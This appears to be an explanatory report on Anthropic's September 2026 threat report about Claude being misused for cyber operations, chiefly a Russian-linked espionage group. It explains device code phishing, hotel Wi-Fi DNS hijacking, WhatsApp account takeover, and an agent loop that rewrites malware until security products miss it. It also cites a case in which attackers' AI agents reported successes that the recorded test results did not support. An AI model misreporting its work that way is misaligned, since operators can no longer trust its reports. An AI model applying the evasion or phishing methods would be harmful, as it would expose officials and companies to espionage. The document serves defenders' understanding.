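# Anthropic's September 2026 Report on Cyberattacks Automated with Claude

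## What did Anthropic report in September 2026?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude to write text and code and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on a computer. A few use it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic periodically publishes threat reports, which describe misuse it has found and stopped. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September 2026 and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Earlier reports came out in March, August and November 2025.

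Anthropic's report covers seven areas of misuse: cyber operations, influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation (training one AI model on the answers of another). Reporters led with different parts of it. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, opened their Reuters story with biological weapons and a suspected Russian spying campaign. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, opened with the skill advantage that state hackers used to have over lone criminals. This reference report covers only the cyber operations, which take up 37 pages of the PDF edition of Anthropic's report.

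### What the company can see

Anthropic can watch an attack take shape because Claude runs on servers that the company operates or rents, and users reach it by sending text over the internet. An agent sends the company much more than a chatbot user's question. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The program on the user's computer sends the model a goal and the relevant files, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next action. Someone who builds malware this way therefore sends Anthropic the unfinished malware, the error messages and the corrections.

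Automated filters scan this traffic, and human investigators look into what seems serious. Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the company used both to find the 832 malicious accounts they analysed.

A company whose model is used to prepare an attack can see the attack before the victim does. A ministry's security team usually first meets malware when it arrives on the ministry's network, by which time the company whose model helped write it may have had the code for days. Anthropic makes the same point about influence operations, saying it may see the planning of a campaign that a social media site sees only once the posts are circulating. It adds that it loses sight of the campaign once it goes live, and then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

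In some of the break-ins, Claude itself ran commands on victims' systems, so the results would have come back through Anthropic's servers and investigators could follow part of the intrusion. They would lose sight of it whenever the attacker typed a command by hand, switched to other software or sold the stolen files. Banning an account also doesn't stop malware that is already running on a victim's machine.

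Attackers also move between AI suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and that an attacker may use different AI models at different points in the work. Each company therefore sees only part of the activity. The security writer Bruce Schneier expected companies to lose even that partial view. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a June post on Schneier on Security, he predicted that by the following year attackers would run models on their own machines, where no company can observe them. Anthropic's cases show that some capable attackers had not done this by the summer of 2026. It is unknown how many others had, because an attacker using a local model leaves no trace at Anthropic.

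### The attackers and their tools

A threat actor is a person or group carrying out or preparing malicious activity. The US standards institute, NIST, defines the term just as broadly, as "an individual or a group posing a threat". Anthropic labels each actor it has observed abusing AI with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. Each label refers to a body of activity, which need not match one person or organisation. For example, GTG-50029 is a single individual, while GTG-50014 includes several clusters of criminals with their own tools and methods.

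Many of these actors used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, writes programs and runs commands for the user. Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the malicious actors in their sample had misused it. Two of its ordinary features come up repeatedly in the September cases.

One is the subagent, an agent that takes on part of a task for another agent, often in parallel with others. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a separate copy of Claude with its own working memory, which does its part of the job and returns only the result. Three subagents that each edit a different file finish in about the time one would take to edit a single file.

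The other is the skill, a reusable file of instructions that tells Claude Code how to do a recurring task. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* advises users to write one when they keep pasting the same checklist or procedure into the chat. Claude then loads the file when a task needs it. Neither feature is specific to hacking. A programmer can use a skill to avoid explaining a code review process every time, and an attacker can do the same with phishing, which is sending deceptive messages that trick people into giving access.

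### The stages of an attack

The kill chain is the series of stages in an attack, from reconnaissance through break-in to data theft and lasting access. The phrase comes from American military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried it over to computer intrusions, drawing on attacks that their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin, had observed between 2004 and 2010. They distinguish seven stages. Suppose that an attacker wants the customer list of Marlow Tiles, an invented importer with forty employees:

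1. Reconnaissance: the attacker reads the firm's website and the public profiles of its staff, and learns that Dana in accounts handles the suppliers' invoices.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides malicious code in a document that looks like an invoice. The code depends on a flaw in the program that opens such documents. If the program's maker does not know of the flaw, so that no fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day.
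3. Delivery: the attacker emails the document to Dana.
4. Exploitation: Dana opens it, and the flaw allows the hidden code to run.
5. Installation: the code puts an implant on Dana's computer. An implant is malware left on a victim's device to give the attacker continuing access.
6. Command and control, or C2: the implant contacts a server that the attacker runs and waits for orders. The term covers all the servers and channels through which an attacker directs implants.
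7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies the customer list.

Two other things on Dana's computer are useful to the attacker. The first is an access token, a digital pass that the firm's email service issued after Dana signed in. Anyone who has it can read Dana's mail from anywhere without a password. The second is an API key, a secret string that lets the firm's software use a paid service, such as an AI model, on the firm's account. The attacker can use it to run an AI model at Marlow's expense.

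When Marlow's technicians later examine the computer, they find the address of the attacker's server and can compute a digital fingerprint of the fake invoice. Each is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that defenders can search for. If Marlow shares them, another importer can check its network for the same address and file. Anthropic published such indicators with several of its cases.

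Hutchins and colleagues argued that this structure helps defenders, because an attacker has to complete every stage and blocking any one of them stops the attack. Attackers also have to reuse tools and servers, since replacing them for each attack would take too much money and effort, so indicators from one attack help to stop the next. Even a zero-day gains an attacker little if the rest of the attack uses a known implant and server. The argument assumes that reuse takes much less money and effort than rebuilding, which is less certain when AI can write the malware.

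Not every intrusion passes through all seven stages. A criminal who buys Dana's access token can sign in without the invoice or the implant. Most of the intrusions that Anthropic groups under GTG-50014 began with stolen credentials of some sort. So Anthropic uses "kill chain" loosely to mean the whole course of an attack.

Anthropic considers AI's effect across the whole kill chain more pronounced than its ability to produce exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, because attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Much public discussion concerns AI producing exploits in large numbers, which Anthropic accepts is also a danger. Anthropic calls the gain from AI uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. For Marlow Tiles, speed might mean an afternoon's work instead of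 a week's, scale might mean forty importers attacked at once, and depth might mean that an attacker who has never seen the firm's accounting system can still find a way around it. Uplift can only be estimated, because nobody can rerun a real campaign without Claude to see how far the attacker would have got.

### The six cases

Anthropic's cyber cases fall under six labels.

| Label | Language or suspected origin | Motive | Main target |
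| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking; suspected Russian state link | Espionage | Ukrainian and European government, military and diplomatic bodies, and drone makers |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective; one speaks French | Money, through data theft and extortion | Companies that hold large stores of customer data, software suppliers especially |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking; probably based in Changsha, China | Espionage | About fifty companies and government agencies, and the makers of security products |
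| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking | Money | Hotel booking and financial technology platforms, later AI companies |
| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking | Money, through resale of stolen AI accounts | People looking for cheap access to Claude |
| GTG-50029 | French-speaking individual | Political | European political parties, media and think tanks, and their software suppliers |

The evidence in the origin column varies in strength. For GTG-50020, GTG-50021 and GTG-50029, the evidence is language, and a Russian-speaking criminal may live anywhere. For GTG-20006, Anthropic goes further and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) explains that Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. ShinyHunters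 is a criminal collective with a record of stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The motive column is also weak for GTG-50029. Anthropic calls this actor a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, but Martin observes that Anthropic does not describe the person's specific motivations.

### The two headline claims

Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic argues that AI models now do much of the work that used to take a team. A campaign against many victims needed people to scout the targets, write the tools, break in and sort the stolen data, and a lone individual could not pay for such a team as a state could. Anthropic cites a hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom kept up a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators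 only a year earlier. Investigators used to take a polished operation as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable.

The report also claims that AI has taken on an increasingly autonomous role in cyber operations. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out steps of the attack directly or coordinated them. Groups of agents did reconnaissance, exploited vulnerabilities and stole data, where an earlier user might have asked a chatbot for advice. People still chose the targets and reviewed the agents' results.

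The claims about autonomy and skill could each be true without the other. A highly trained spy may automate nearly everything, and a beginner may get into a network by asking Claude one question at a time. To judge autonomy, an investigator needs a record of who decided what, and Anthropic holds a good part of that record because the model's work passed through its servers. Traffic to the model is a much poorer guide to skill, because the investigator has to know how able the attackers were to begin with and what they would have managed without Claude.

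### How Anthropic chose the cases

Anthropic writes that the cases it selected "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel threat activity it has identified to date. Such cases can show that something has happened, for instance that one person working alone broke into several political organisations, but not how often it happens or how many people tried the same with Claude and failed. Martin notes that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects.

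The study by Guru and colleagues partly fills the gap. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that overlaps with the September report's by about four months. Of the 832 actors, 574 (69 per cent) used AI to develop capabilities such as malware before an attack. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a victim's network). In the September cases, by contrast, AI repeatedly operates inside victims' networks.

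The sample is also incomplete, because Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. They did find a shift toward activity like that in the September cases. The share of actors at medium risk or above, on a score that Anthropic designed, rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

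Anthropic traced the malicious cyber activity to its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and found none on Fable or Mythos, its most capable class. Across all seven areas of misuse, the only case involving Fable or Mythos was one of illicit distillation. Anthropic mentions safeguards that limit what Mythos will do in harmful cyber tasks, and these may well have kept attackers away. Limited access is also a likely reason. On 3 June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the company was still studying its most capable model before making it available to the wider public, so few attackers could have used it for about six of the nine months in question.

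## What did the Russian-linked group do in Ukraine and Europe?

GTG-20006 is a spy group that used Claude to steal email, private messages and drone technology, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic singles out one of the group's operators, a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". The group had implants for Windows computers, a kit for breaking into phones, a program that steals passwords saved in browsers, a phishing platform and a console for managing the accounts it had taken over. It used AI to help run these tools and rework them when necessary.

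### The targets

More than 20 organisations appear in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They include government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most are in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a few in the Middle East and Asia. The group also attacked people connected to US foreign policy. Members of Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service appeared most often, followed by companies that make drones or drone parts.

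Anthropic lists two exceptions to the group's focus on Ukraine and drones: a Southeast Asian government body for shipping and vessel tracking, and a North African government's technology authority. It doesn't explain what the group wanted from either, although the theft from the North African authority was one of the largest in the case.

The figure of 20 includes organisations that the group only planned to attack or examined from outside, so not all of them were victims. The group also scanned the email services and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. That is already more than 20, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the two counts are related. A scan sends requests to a system over the internet and records the replies. It takes nothing from the organisation, but the replies may show an attacker where to try next.

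In this early work, the group used AI to fingerprint the email and remote access systems, which means identifying the products from their replies. The AI also gathered information from public sources, which the group turned into lists of people to phish. An analyst could do all this by hand, but doing it for two dozen organisations would be slow and tedious.

### Device code phishing

The group gained access mainly through device code phishing, in which the victim approves the attacker's sign-in on a genuine page. The technique abuses a sign-in method meant for televisions, printers and other devices on which typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, which its owner types into a sign-in page on a phone or laptop. Once the owner has signed in there, the service gives the device access. This is safe as long as the person typing the code owns the device.

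Suppose that the group wants the mail of Olena, an invented procurement officer at a Ukrainian ministry:

1. The attacker's computer starts a sign-in with Microsoft as if it were a television, and Microsoft issues a code.
2. The attacker emails the code to Olena, with a message that seems to come from an embassy and asks her to enter it to open a shared document.
3. Olena follows the link to Microsoft's real sign-in page. She enters the code and her password, and confirms the sign-in on her phone as she does every morning.
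4. Microsoft issues an access token to the device that asked for the code, which is the attacker's computer.
5. The attacker uses the token to read Olena's mail.

Olena has done what most security training asks. She checked that the web address was right, and she successfully used multifactor authentication, the second check on her phone. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues point out in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, a July 2026 report from the security company ReliaQuest, that an attacker who gets in this way has already satisfied the second check and never needs to collect a password on a fake page.

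Russian spies were using device code phishing well before the events in Anthropic's report. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published on 31 July 2026, dates its use by Midnight Blizzard, the suspected culprit, back to August 2024. GTG-20006 used AI to automate the work of running a phishing campaign. It built AI workflows to think up web addresses that resembled a ministry's, register them, set up the servers, send the emails and watch for anyone who fell for them. Claude Code skills drove the workflows, and the human operator mainly stepped in to refine a skill when needed.

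The group managed its device code phishing with a framework named Embassy Kit, part of a larger platform for spying on cloud email. It used the platform to steal Microsoft 365 tokens from diplomats and government staff, and then email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation.

A stolen token eventually stops working, so the group also used AI to automate a way to keep its access. It registered its own devices in the victim's tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that belongs to one organisation. The ministry's records would then list the attacker's computer alongside the ministry's laptops. Olena's technicians might notice something odd and reset her password, but Capraro and colleagues warn that a device registered by an attacker keeps its access even after password resets and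 ended sessions. To remove that access, someone has to find the device in the records and delete it.

In some intrusions, AI under the operators' direction also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved between machines on their networks. Anthropic doesn't say how many intrusions involved AI in this way or what share of the commands came from a person.

It is also unclear whether Claude was the only model the group used. Anthropic usually writes that the group used "AI", and names Claude when describing the phishing skills and the altering of malware that security products had detected. Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation. The group may therefore have used models from both companies, though neither Microsoft nor Anthropic says it did.

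### Hotel Wi-Fi

GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that operate guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used DNS hijacking to send guests' traffic to its own servers. When officials and drone engineers travel, they often connect through networks like these, which their employers don't control.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server. A laptop that joins a Wi-Fi network normally uses the DNS server that the network assigns. In DNS hijacking, an attacker changes the addresses that DNS returns, and can then send someone who types a correct name to the wrong machine. GTG-20006 used administrators' credentials from the Wi-Fi companies to point the companies' DNS records to its own servers. Guests who connected then sent the group their traffic, their internet address and an identifier for their device.

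The guests didn't have to open an email or click on a link for this to happen. Hotel Wi-Fi also gives an attacker a natural place to put a false page, because most hotel networks start with a captive portal, the web page where guests expect to enter a room number or accept the terms before getting online. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026) explains that Windows opens the browser at an unencrypted web address, and the network intercepts the request and substitutes the portal. Since the network already intercepts this request when guests join, GTG-20006 only had to change the response.

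DNS hijacking alone is often not enough, because most websites now encrypt their traffic and prove their identity with a certificate. If Olena tries to read her mail at a hotel and lands on an impostor's server, her browser should warn her that the server can't prove it belongs to Microsoft. The attackers got around this in two ways.

One method combined the hijacked portal with device code phishing. From 16 July, some of the fake portal pages Microsoft observed directed guests to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, so the certificate was valid and the browser had no reason to show a warning. Microsoft didn't consider the method fundamentally new, but thought guests might more readily believe such a request while joining a network. Capraro and colleagues also saw it in a limited number of cases.

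The other way was ClickFix, in which a web page reports a fake error and gives the victim instructions for fixing it that actually run the attacker's malware. Microsoft shows one page that imitates a Windows tool for repairing drivers and another that looks like a failed Google verification check. Because victims run the malware themselves, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the browser or in Windows.

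At the hotels, the lure could appear before a guest had visited any website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals* describes how, when a device joined the network and automatically checked whether it was online, the attackers responded with a page offering a browser or operating system update. Guests who accepted it on a Windows computer could get an implant that recorded their keystrokes, copied their files and switched on the microphone and camera. Microsoft also found instructions for installing an Android app, which it took as a sign that the attackers might be targeting phones. Anthropic is more definite, reporting lures for Windows, Android and iOS, but does not say how many guests fell for them.

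#### How the group got into the Wi-Fi companies

In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had gained control of the networks. It had noticed that many of the affected venues used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had reached services the venues shared. Capraro and colleagues thought, with low to medium confidence, that the attackers had found management pages exposed to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords.

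Anthropic found that the group had broken into at least three Wi-Fi vendors, which supports Microsoft's suspicion because a vendor's systems are the kind of service that several hotels share. The finding is also consistent with weak passwords, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the group obtained the administrators' credentials.

#### Which guests the group wanted

Capraro and colleagues, outside researchers who studied the campaign, found hijacked gateways in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The people connecting through them worked in finance, law, health care, energy, retail and other fields. The researchers concluded that the attackers were targeting business travellers in general.

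Anthropic, which could see more of what happened next, reported that the group had also stolen guest information from hotel management systems and combined it with data from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue. The group was particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers. The two accounts are compatible because a hijacked gateway affects every guest in the building, so a retail manager's laptop would appear in the traffic whether or not the spies wanted it.

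Much less is known about how the attackers used AI at the hotels. Microsoft wrote that they used it "to support a significant portion of these operations". Cimpanu (2026), in *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks*, found this the most interesting thing in Microsoft's post and regretted that the company gave no details. Microsoft did point to one piece of malware whose tidy explanatory comments suggested that an AI model had helped write it. Anthropic's September report has far more on the group's use of AI, but it covers the whole operation and doesn't separate out the hotels.

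### WhatsApp accounts and live cameras

WhatsApp lets people link extra devices, such as a laptop, to their account to read and answer messages. GTG-20006 used this feature to read other people's conversations. It ran headless browsers, which are web browsers without a visible window that a program can control, and linked them to victims' accounts as companion devices. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect the messages in this case, because WhatsApp treats the linked browser as one of the account holder's own devices.

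The group then exported Russian- and Ukrainian-language conversations in bulk. It turned off read receipts, the marks that show when someone has opened a message, so that victims wouldn't notice someone else reading. Part of the platform was a freely available library for automating WhatsApp. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic doesn't describe how the group got the victims' accounts to accept the new devices.

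The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) highlights the WhatsApp takeovers as one of Anthropic's additions to what Microsoft had already made public. Another addition is the group's interest in surveillance cameras. The group found flaws in how some camera streaming services checked users' permissions, and used them to list the services' users and collect tokens that gave access to their live video. Anthropic doesn't identify the services or say where the cameras were, so it is hard to judge what the group gained.

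### Drone technology, mail and identity records

The drone thefts have the most obvious military value of anything in the case. The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a maker of military drones. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which lets a drone interpret what its camera sees. Such a kit contains the code and documentation that engineers need to build products with the system.

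The group spent several days reverse-engineering the vision system, which means working backwards from the finished software to how the product is designed. It recovered four things:

- the architecture of the product
- the bill of materials, which lists the hardware components inside it
- the suppliers on which the manufacturer depended
- details of a product that the manufacturer had not yet announced

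An opponent could use the first two to look for weaknesses in the drone or to copy it. The group was already reading component makers' mail, so the list of suppliers could also give it its next targets. Martin reports that the group used Claude for the reverse engineering. Anthropic doesn't name the tool in its description of those days, but says the group used AI at every point in its operations.

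The group copied the most records in a North African country. It stole credentials for the government technology authority's VPN appliance, which staff use to connect to the internal network from outside. It used the credentials to get in and then took over the central account server, which controls who may sign in to what. From there it copied more than 300,000 national identity records and commercial registry data on more than half a million companies operating in the country.

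Across the campaign, the group collected hundreds of gigabytes of data and used AI to extract and organise it. Spies who steal that much need a way to find the important messages, and few people can both read Ukrainian and understand drone firmware. Anthropic doesn't describe how well the AI sorted the data, but even rough sorting would help an analyst start with the most promising mailboxes.

### Who was behind it?

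Besides the link to Midnight Blizzard, Anthropic says only that JackPoterz's methods and choice of targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. It also notes that the group stole data and delivered malware at the hotels using the method Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch.

Microsoft is more definite, attributing the hotel campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers a smaller team or strand of activity within Midnight Blizzard. According to Microsoft, Storm-2945's AI-assisted operations began in February 2026 with targeted phishing for device codes and similar sign-in codes. The attackers then registered devices in the victims' tenants and collected data from Microsoft 365. The hotel campaign followed in early May.

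Microsoft gives several reasons for connecting Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard:

- Storm-2945 has technical similarities to Storm-2372, an earlier Midnight Blizzard sub-cluster that specialised in getting initial access and phished for device codes throughout 2025.
- It extracts email through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read data in Microsoft 365.
- It approaches people through commercial messaging apps.
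- It chooses very similar victims.

None of these similarities is conclusive alone. Other attackers also use device code phishing, and any of them could read about Midnight Blizzard's methods and copy them. The choice of victims makes an ordinary criminal gang unlikely, since a military college's email would earn it little money, but a different Russian agency could have the same interests. Together, the similarities make a reasonable case, but Microsoft doesn't describe the technical ones in detail, so outsiders can't check the similarities that would be hardest to imitate.

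There is also good reason to think GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same people. Both phished for device codes, registered their own devices in victims' tenants, took Microsoft 365 mail and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. The implant Microsoft found at the hotels posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes an item named CloudSyncSvc. However, the two companies had worked together on the investigation before Microsoft published in July, so Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence than an independent attribution would be.

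The US and UK governments had linked Midnight Blizzard as a whole to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, before the hotel campaign came to light. It was Microsoft that judged the group to be behind this campaign.

### The similar campaign by Russian military intelligence

When ReliaQuest first reported the hotel hijackings on 23 July, it thought they looked like the work of a different Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and others call APT28 or Fancy Bear. IC3's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint official advisory, identifies that group as military unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

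Fortune's *Hackers With Ties to Russia Target Hotels Across Europe* (2017), a Reuters report, described an earlier APT28 campaign that July against hotel guests in eight mostly European countries. Researchers at the security firm FireEye thought the group was probably trying to steal travellers' passwords over hotel Wi-Fi to infect their employers' networks back home.

A much closer parallel is a campaign that Microsoft reported in April 2026, which security researchers call FrostArmada. Microsoft said Forest Blizzard had been taking over poorly secured home and small-office routers since at least August 2025, and changing their settings to send DNS requests to its own servers. Microsoft counted more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected. Krebs on Security (2026) put the reach at more than 18,000 networks.

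| | Router campaign (FrostArmada) | Hotel campaign (CaptiveCrunch) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Group | Forest Blizzard | Storm-2945, within Midnight Blizzard |
| Russian agency | GRU, military intelligence | SVR, foreign intelligence |
| Known start | August 2025 or earlier | Early May 2026 |
| Equipment | Routers in homes and small offices | Gateways for guest Wi-Fi |
| Traffic diverted | Requests for selected websites; the rest usually went through normally | Every DNS request, in the cases that Capraro and colleagues examined |
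| Way into accounts or devices | Reading traffic to Outlook on the web, if the victim ignored a certificate warning | Device code phishing, and malware disguised as updates |

Capraro and colleagues noticed some of these differences at the time and did not attribute the hotel campaign to APT28. The methods were similar, but the researchers found no shared code, and the campaign's web addresses and servers didn't match any that APT28 had used before. The device code phishing was also new. In about a third of the cases, the hotel attackers also tried to route the rest of a device's traffic through their own server by abusing a feature that finds network settings automatically. The researchers couldn't confirm that this ever worked, and they had not seen the technique in accounts of FrostArmada. They also suggested that diverting every request, instead of a chosen few, might point to a less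 skilled or less careful group than APT28.

A week later, Microsoft acknowledged that the hotel attacks resembled Forest Blizzard's DNS hijacking but still attributed them to Storm-2945. Its reasons for the link to Midnight Blizzard mostly concern what the attackers did after reaching a victim, such as phishing for device codes and extracting mail through Microsoft Graph. The DNS hijacking was weaker evidence of who was responsible, since two agencies can easily arrive at the same method, or one can copy it from press reports. Microsoft had published its description of the router campaign in April, about a month before it first saw the hotel hijackings.

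## How did the Russian-linked group use AI to rebuild detected malware?

GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, then change and rebuild any detected tools. Anthropic presents this as its main example of AI's growing autonomy in cyber operations and concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Whether that is right depends on how quickly the group could produce a working replacement and on what defenders look for when they search for malware.

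### The older cycle

Security products recognise much of the malware they catch by its signature, a pattern that identifies a particular program. The signature may be a fingerprint of the whole file or a distinctive piece of code inside it.

Suppose spies put an implant on the laptop of Olena, the invented procurement officer. A technician at the ministry finds it and sends a copy to a security company. An analyst there finds code in the implant that no ordinary program contains and writes a signature for it, which the company sends to all its customers. The implant is now useless against the ministry and every other customer that installs the signature, including those the spies hadn't yet attacked.

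According to Anthropic, espionage groups traditionally responded to detection by building a new set of tools, using it until defenders had signatures for it too, and starting again. Defenders couldn't end this cycle, but they could make it slow and difficult for the groups, because few people can write a good implant and the work takes time.

Before AI, attackers already had ways to reduce the work of rebuilding detected malware. Changing almost anything in a file changes its fingerprint, and many criminals use builders, programs that produce variants of the same malware. In its analysis of a malicious script called Slopoly, IBM says it is standard practice for builders to give each copy different random settings and function names. However, a builder can only make the changes its programmer thought of, and an analyst who finds a part that stays the same can write one signature that detects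 all the copies. An AI agent can read the code and rewrite whichever part a security product has flagged.

### The toolkit

Anthropic lists five pieces of Windows malware: PowerChrome, WUEngine, Shadow C2, MiniPlasma and CloudSyncSvc. It doesn't explain what each one does. For Android phones, the group had GiftDrop, a renamed version of an existing surveillance program called GiftsExpress. For iPhones, it had DarkSword, an exploit chain, which is a series of exploits that together break into a device.

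Microsoft calls the main implant from the hotel campaign CornFlake and a smaller program ChocoShell. ChocoShell steals saved passwords, access tokens and the cookies that keep people signed in to websites. The operators manage infected computers from a web console that Microsoft calls FruitStone. CornFlake is probably the malware Anthropic calls CloudSyncSvc, judging by its similar cover name, but neither company has published a list matching the names.

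### The rebuilding loop

As Anthropic describes it, the loop had four steps:

1. Agents monitored whether known security products detected the group's tools.
2. When a product flagged a tool, the agents modified the code and built a new version.
3. They kept changing the tool until it went undetected.
4. The group put the finished tool on disposable servers, and victims' computers downloaded it from there during the phishing, ClickFix and DNS hijacking operations.

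Attackers were already using AI to improve malware. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to help develop and refine Windows malware and to debug code. GTG-20006 went further by connecting the model to its detection tests, so that a failed test led directly to another attempt. Its operators no longer had to notice the detection, work out what caused it and ask for a fix.

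Anthropic writes that the group designed the agents to keep rebuilding a tool until it was undetected, but gives no figures for how often they succeeded, how many attempts they needed or how long a rebuild took. A tool that passes every product the agents check can still set off an alert at a ministry that uses a different product, or the same one with stricter settings.

Agents' own accounts of their success may be unreliable. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a different attacker, linked to ransomware and data theft, who used AI agents to develop malware and test it against several security products, including Sophos' own. The attacker's framework produced nearly 80 modules. The agents reported that most of them failed at first, but that almost all succeeded after further rounds. Sophos found that the recorded test results didn't necessarily support this, and couldn't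 tell why. People also reviewed the work and directed the testing, so this attacker's system was less automated than the one Anthropic describes.

If GTG-20006's agents made similar mistakes, the group would have sent out tools it wrongly believed were safe from detection. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened. The agents' reports may have been accurate, since Sophos studied another group with a different setup.

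Attackers risk discovery when they test a new tool against a security product, because the product may report the tool to the manufacturer. Sophos discovered its attacker this way, when a computer running its product raised alerts about files in a folder named "test". Writing the tool with Claude likewise exposes it to Anthropic.

### What Microsoft saw

Microsoft investigated the malware on victims' computers and the attackers' servers. It observed the group "rapidly iterating" on CornFlake, whose customisable features included the fake windows shown to victims and the methods for avoiding detection. This supports Anthropic's account that the toolkit changed quickly.

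FruitStone includes a step-by-step wizard for building new versions of the CornFlake implant. An operator chooses what the implant should collect, ticks options for avoiding detection, and can send the new version to a computer they have already infected. Attackers had builders like this before AI, and the wizard could account for some of the variety Microsoft saw, so that variety doesn't show that AI made the changes.

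The program ChocoShell is better evidence of AI use. Its tidy comments, which made Microsoft suspect that an AI model had helped, refer explicitly to Microsoft's detection signatures and explain particular choices about how to avoid them. IBM likewise took extensive comments, careful error handling and accurately named variables as signs that a language model had written Slopoly.

The references to signatures fit the loop Anthropic describes, because an agent that had just learned which detection caught the last version might well note it beside the new code. But a methodical human programmer might do the same, and Microsoft says only that the author "might have" used AI.

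A lack of tidy comments also does not show that malware was written without AI. Check Point Research (2026) examined VoidLink, which a developer built with AI, and found that nothing revealed the AI's role until the developer made an unrelated security mistake. The rest of GTG-20006's malware could therefore be just as dependent on AI as ChocoShell without showing signs of it.

### Has the cost moved to defenders?

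A simple model helps to test Anthropic's claim. Suppose that a tool works for D days before defenders detect it, and that the attacker then takes R days to replace it. Each cycle lasts D + R days, and the attacker has a working tool for D of them. The tool is therefore usable for this share of the time:

D / (D + R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 3 days. If a programmer needs two weeks to build a replacement (R = 14), the attacker has a working tool for 3 of every 17 days, or about 18 per cent of the time. If an AI agent needs six hours (R = 0.25), the share rises to about 92 per cent.

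The table also includes two modeled cases in which defenders detect each tool in half the time, to show what they gain by working faster. It lists how many signatures they would have to write in a year if each new version needed one.

| Days until detection (D) | Days to replace (R) | Share of time usable | Signatures needed in a year |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 14 | 18% | 21 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 10% | 24 |
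| 3 | 0.25 | 92% | 112 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 86% | 209 |

If defenders detect tools twice as fast, they nearly halve the time the slow attacker can work, and they write three more signatures a year. Against the fast attacker, the same change reduces that time by only six percentage points and requires almost a hundred more signatures. This is the strongest case for saying that the burden of detection has shifted from the attacker to defenders, who do more work for less benefit while the attacker pays for some more use of an AI model.

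There is little outside evidence on whether six hours is a realistic value for R. Check Point Research found that VoidLink had its first working implant about a week after development began. With R at 7 days and D still at 3, the share would be 30 per cent. But that developer was creating a new implant, and changing an existing one should usually take less time. Arctic Wolf, a security company, observed attackers using language models to get from broken prototypes to usable malware faster than they could have alone. AI therefore probably shortens R considerably, but nobody outside Anthropic and the group knows what R was in this case.

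The model leaves out several important factors, including that a well-funded spy agency can keep a spare implant ready, which reduces R to almost nothing without AI. For such an attacker, AI mainly saves the money and labour of making the spare, so the difference between 18 and 92 per cent overstates what the group gained.

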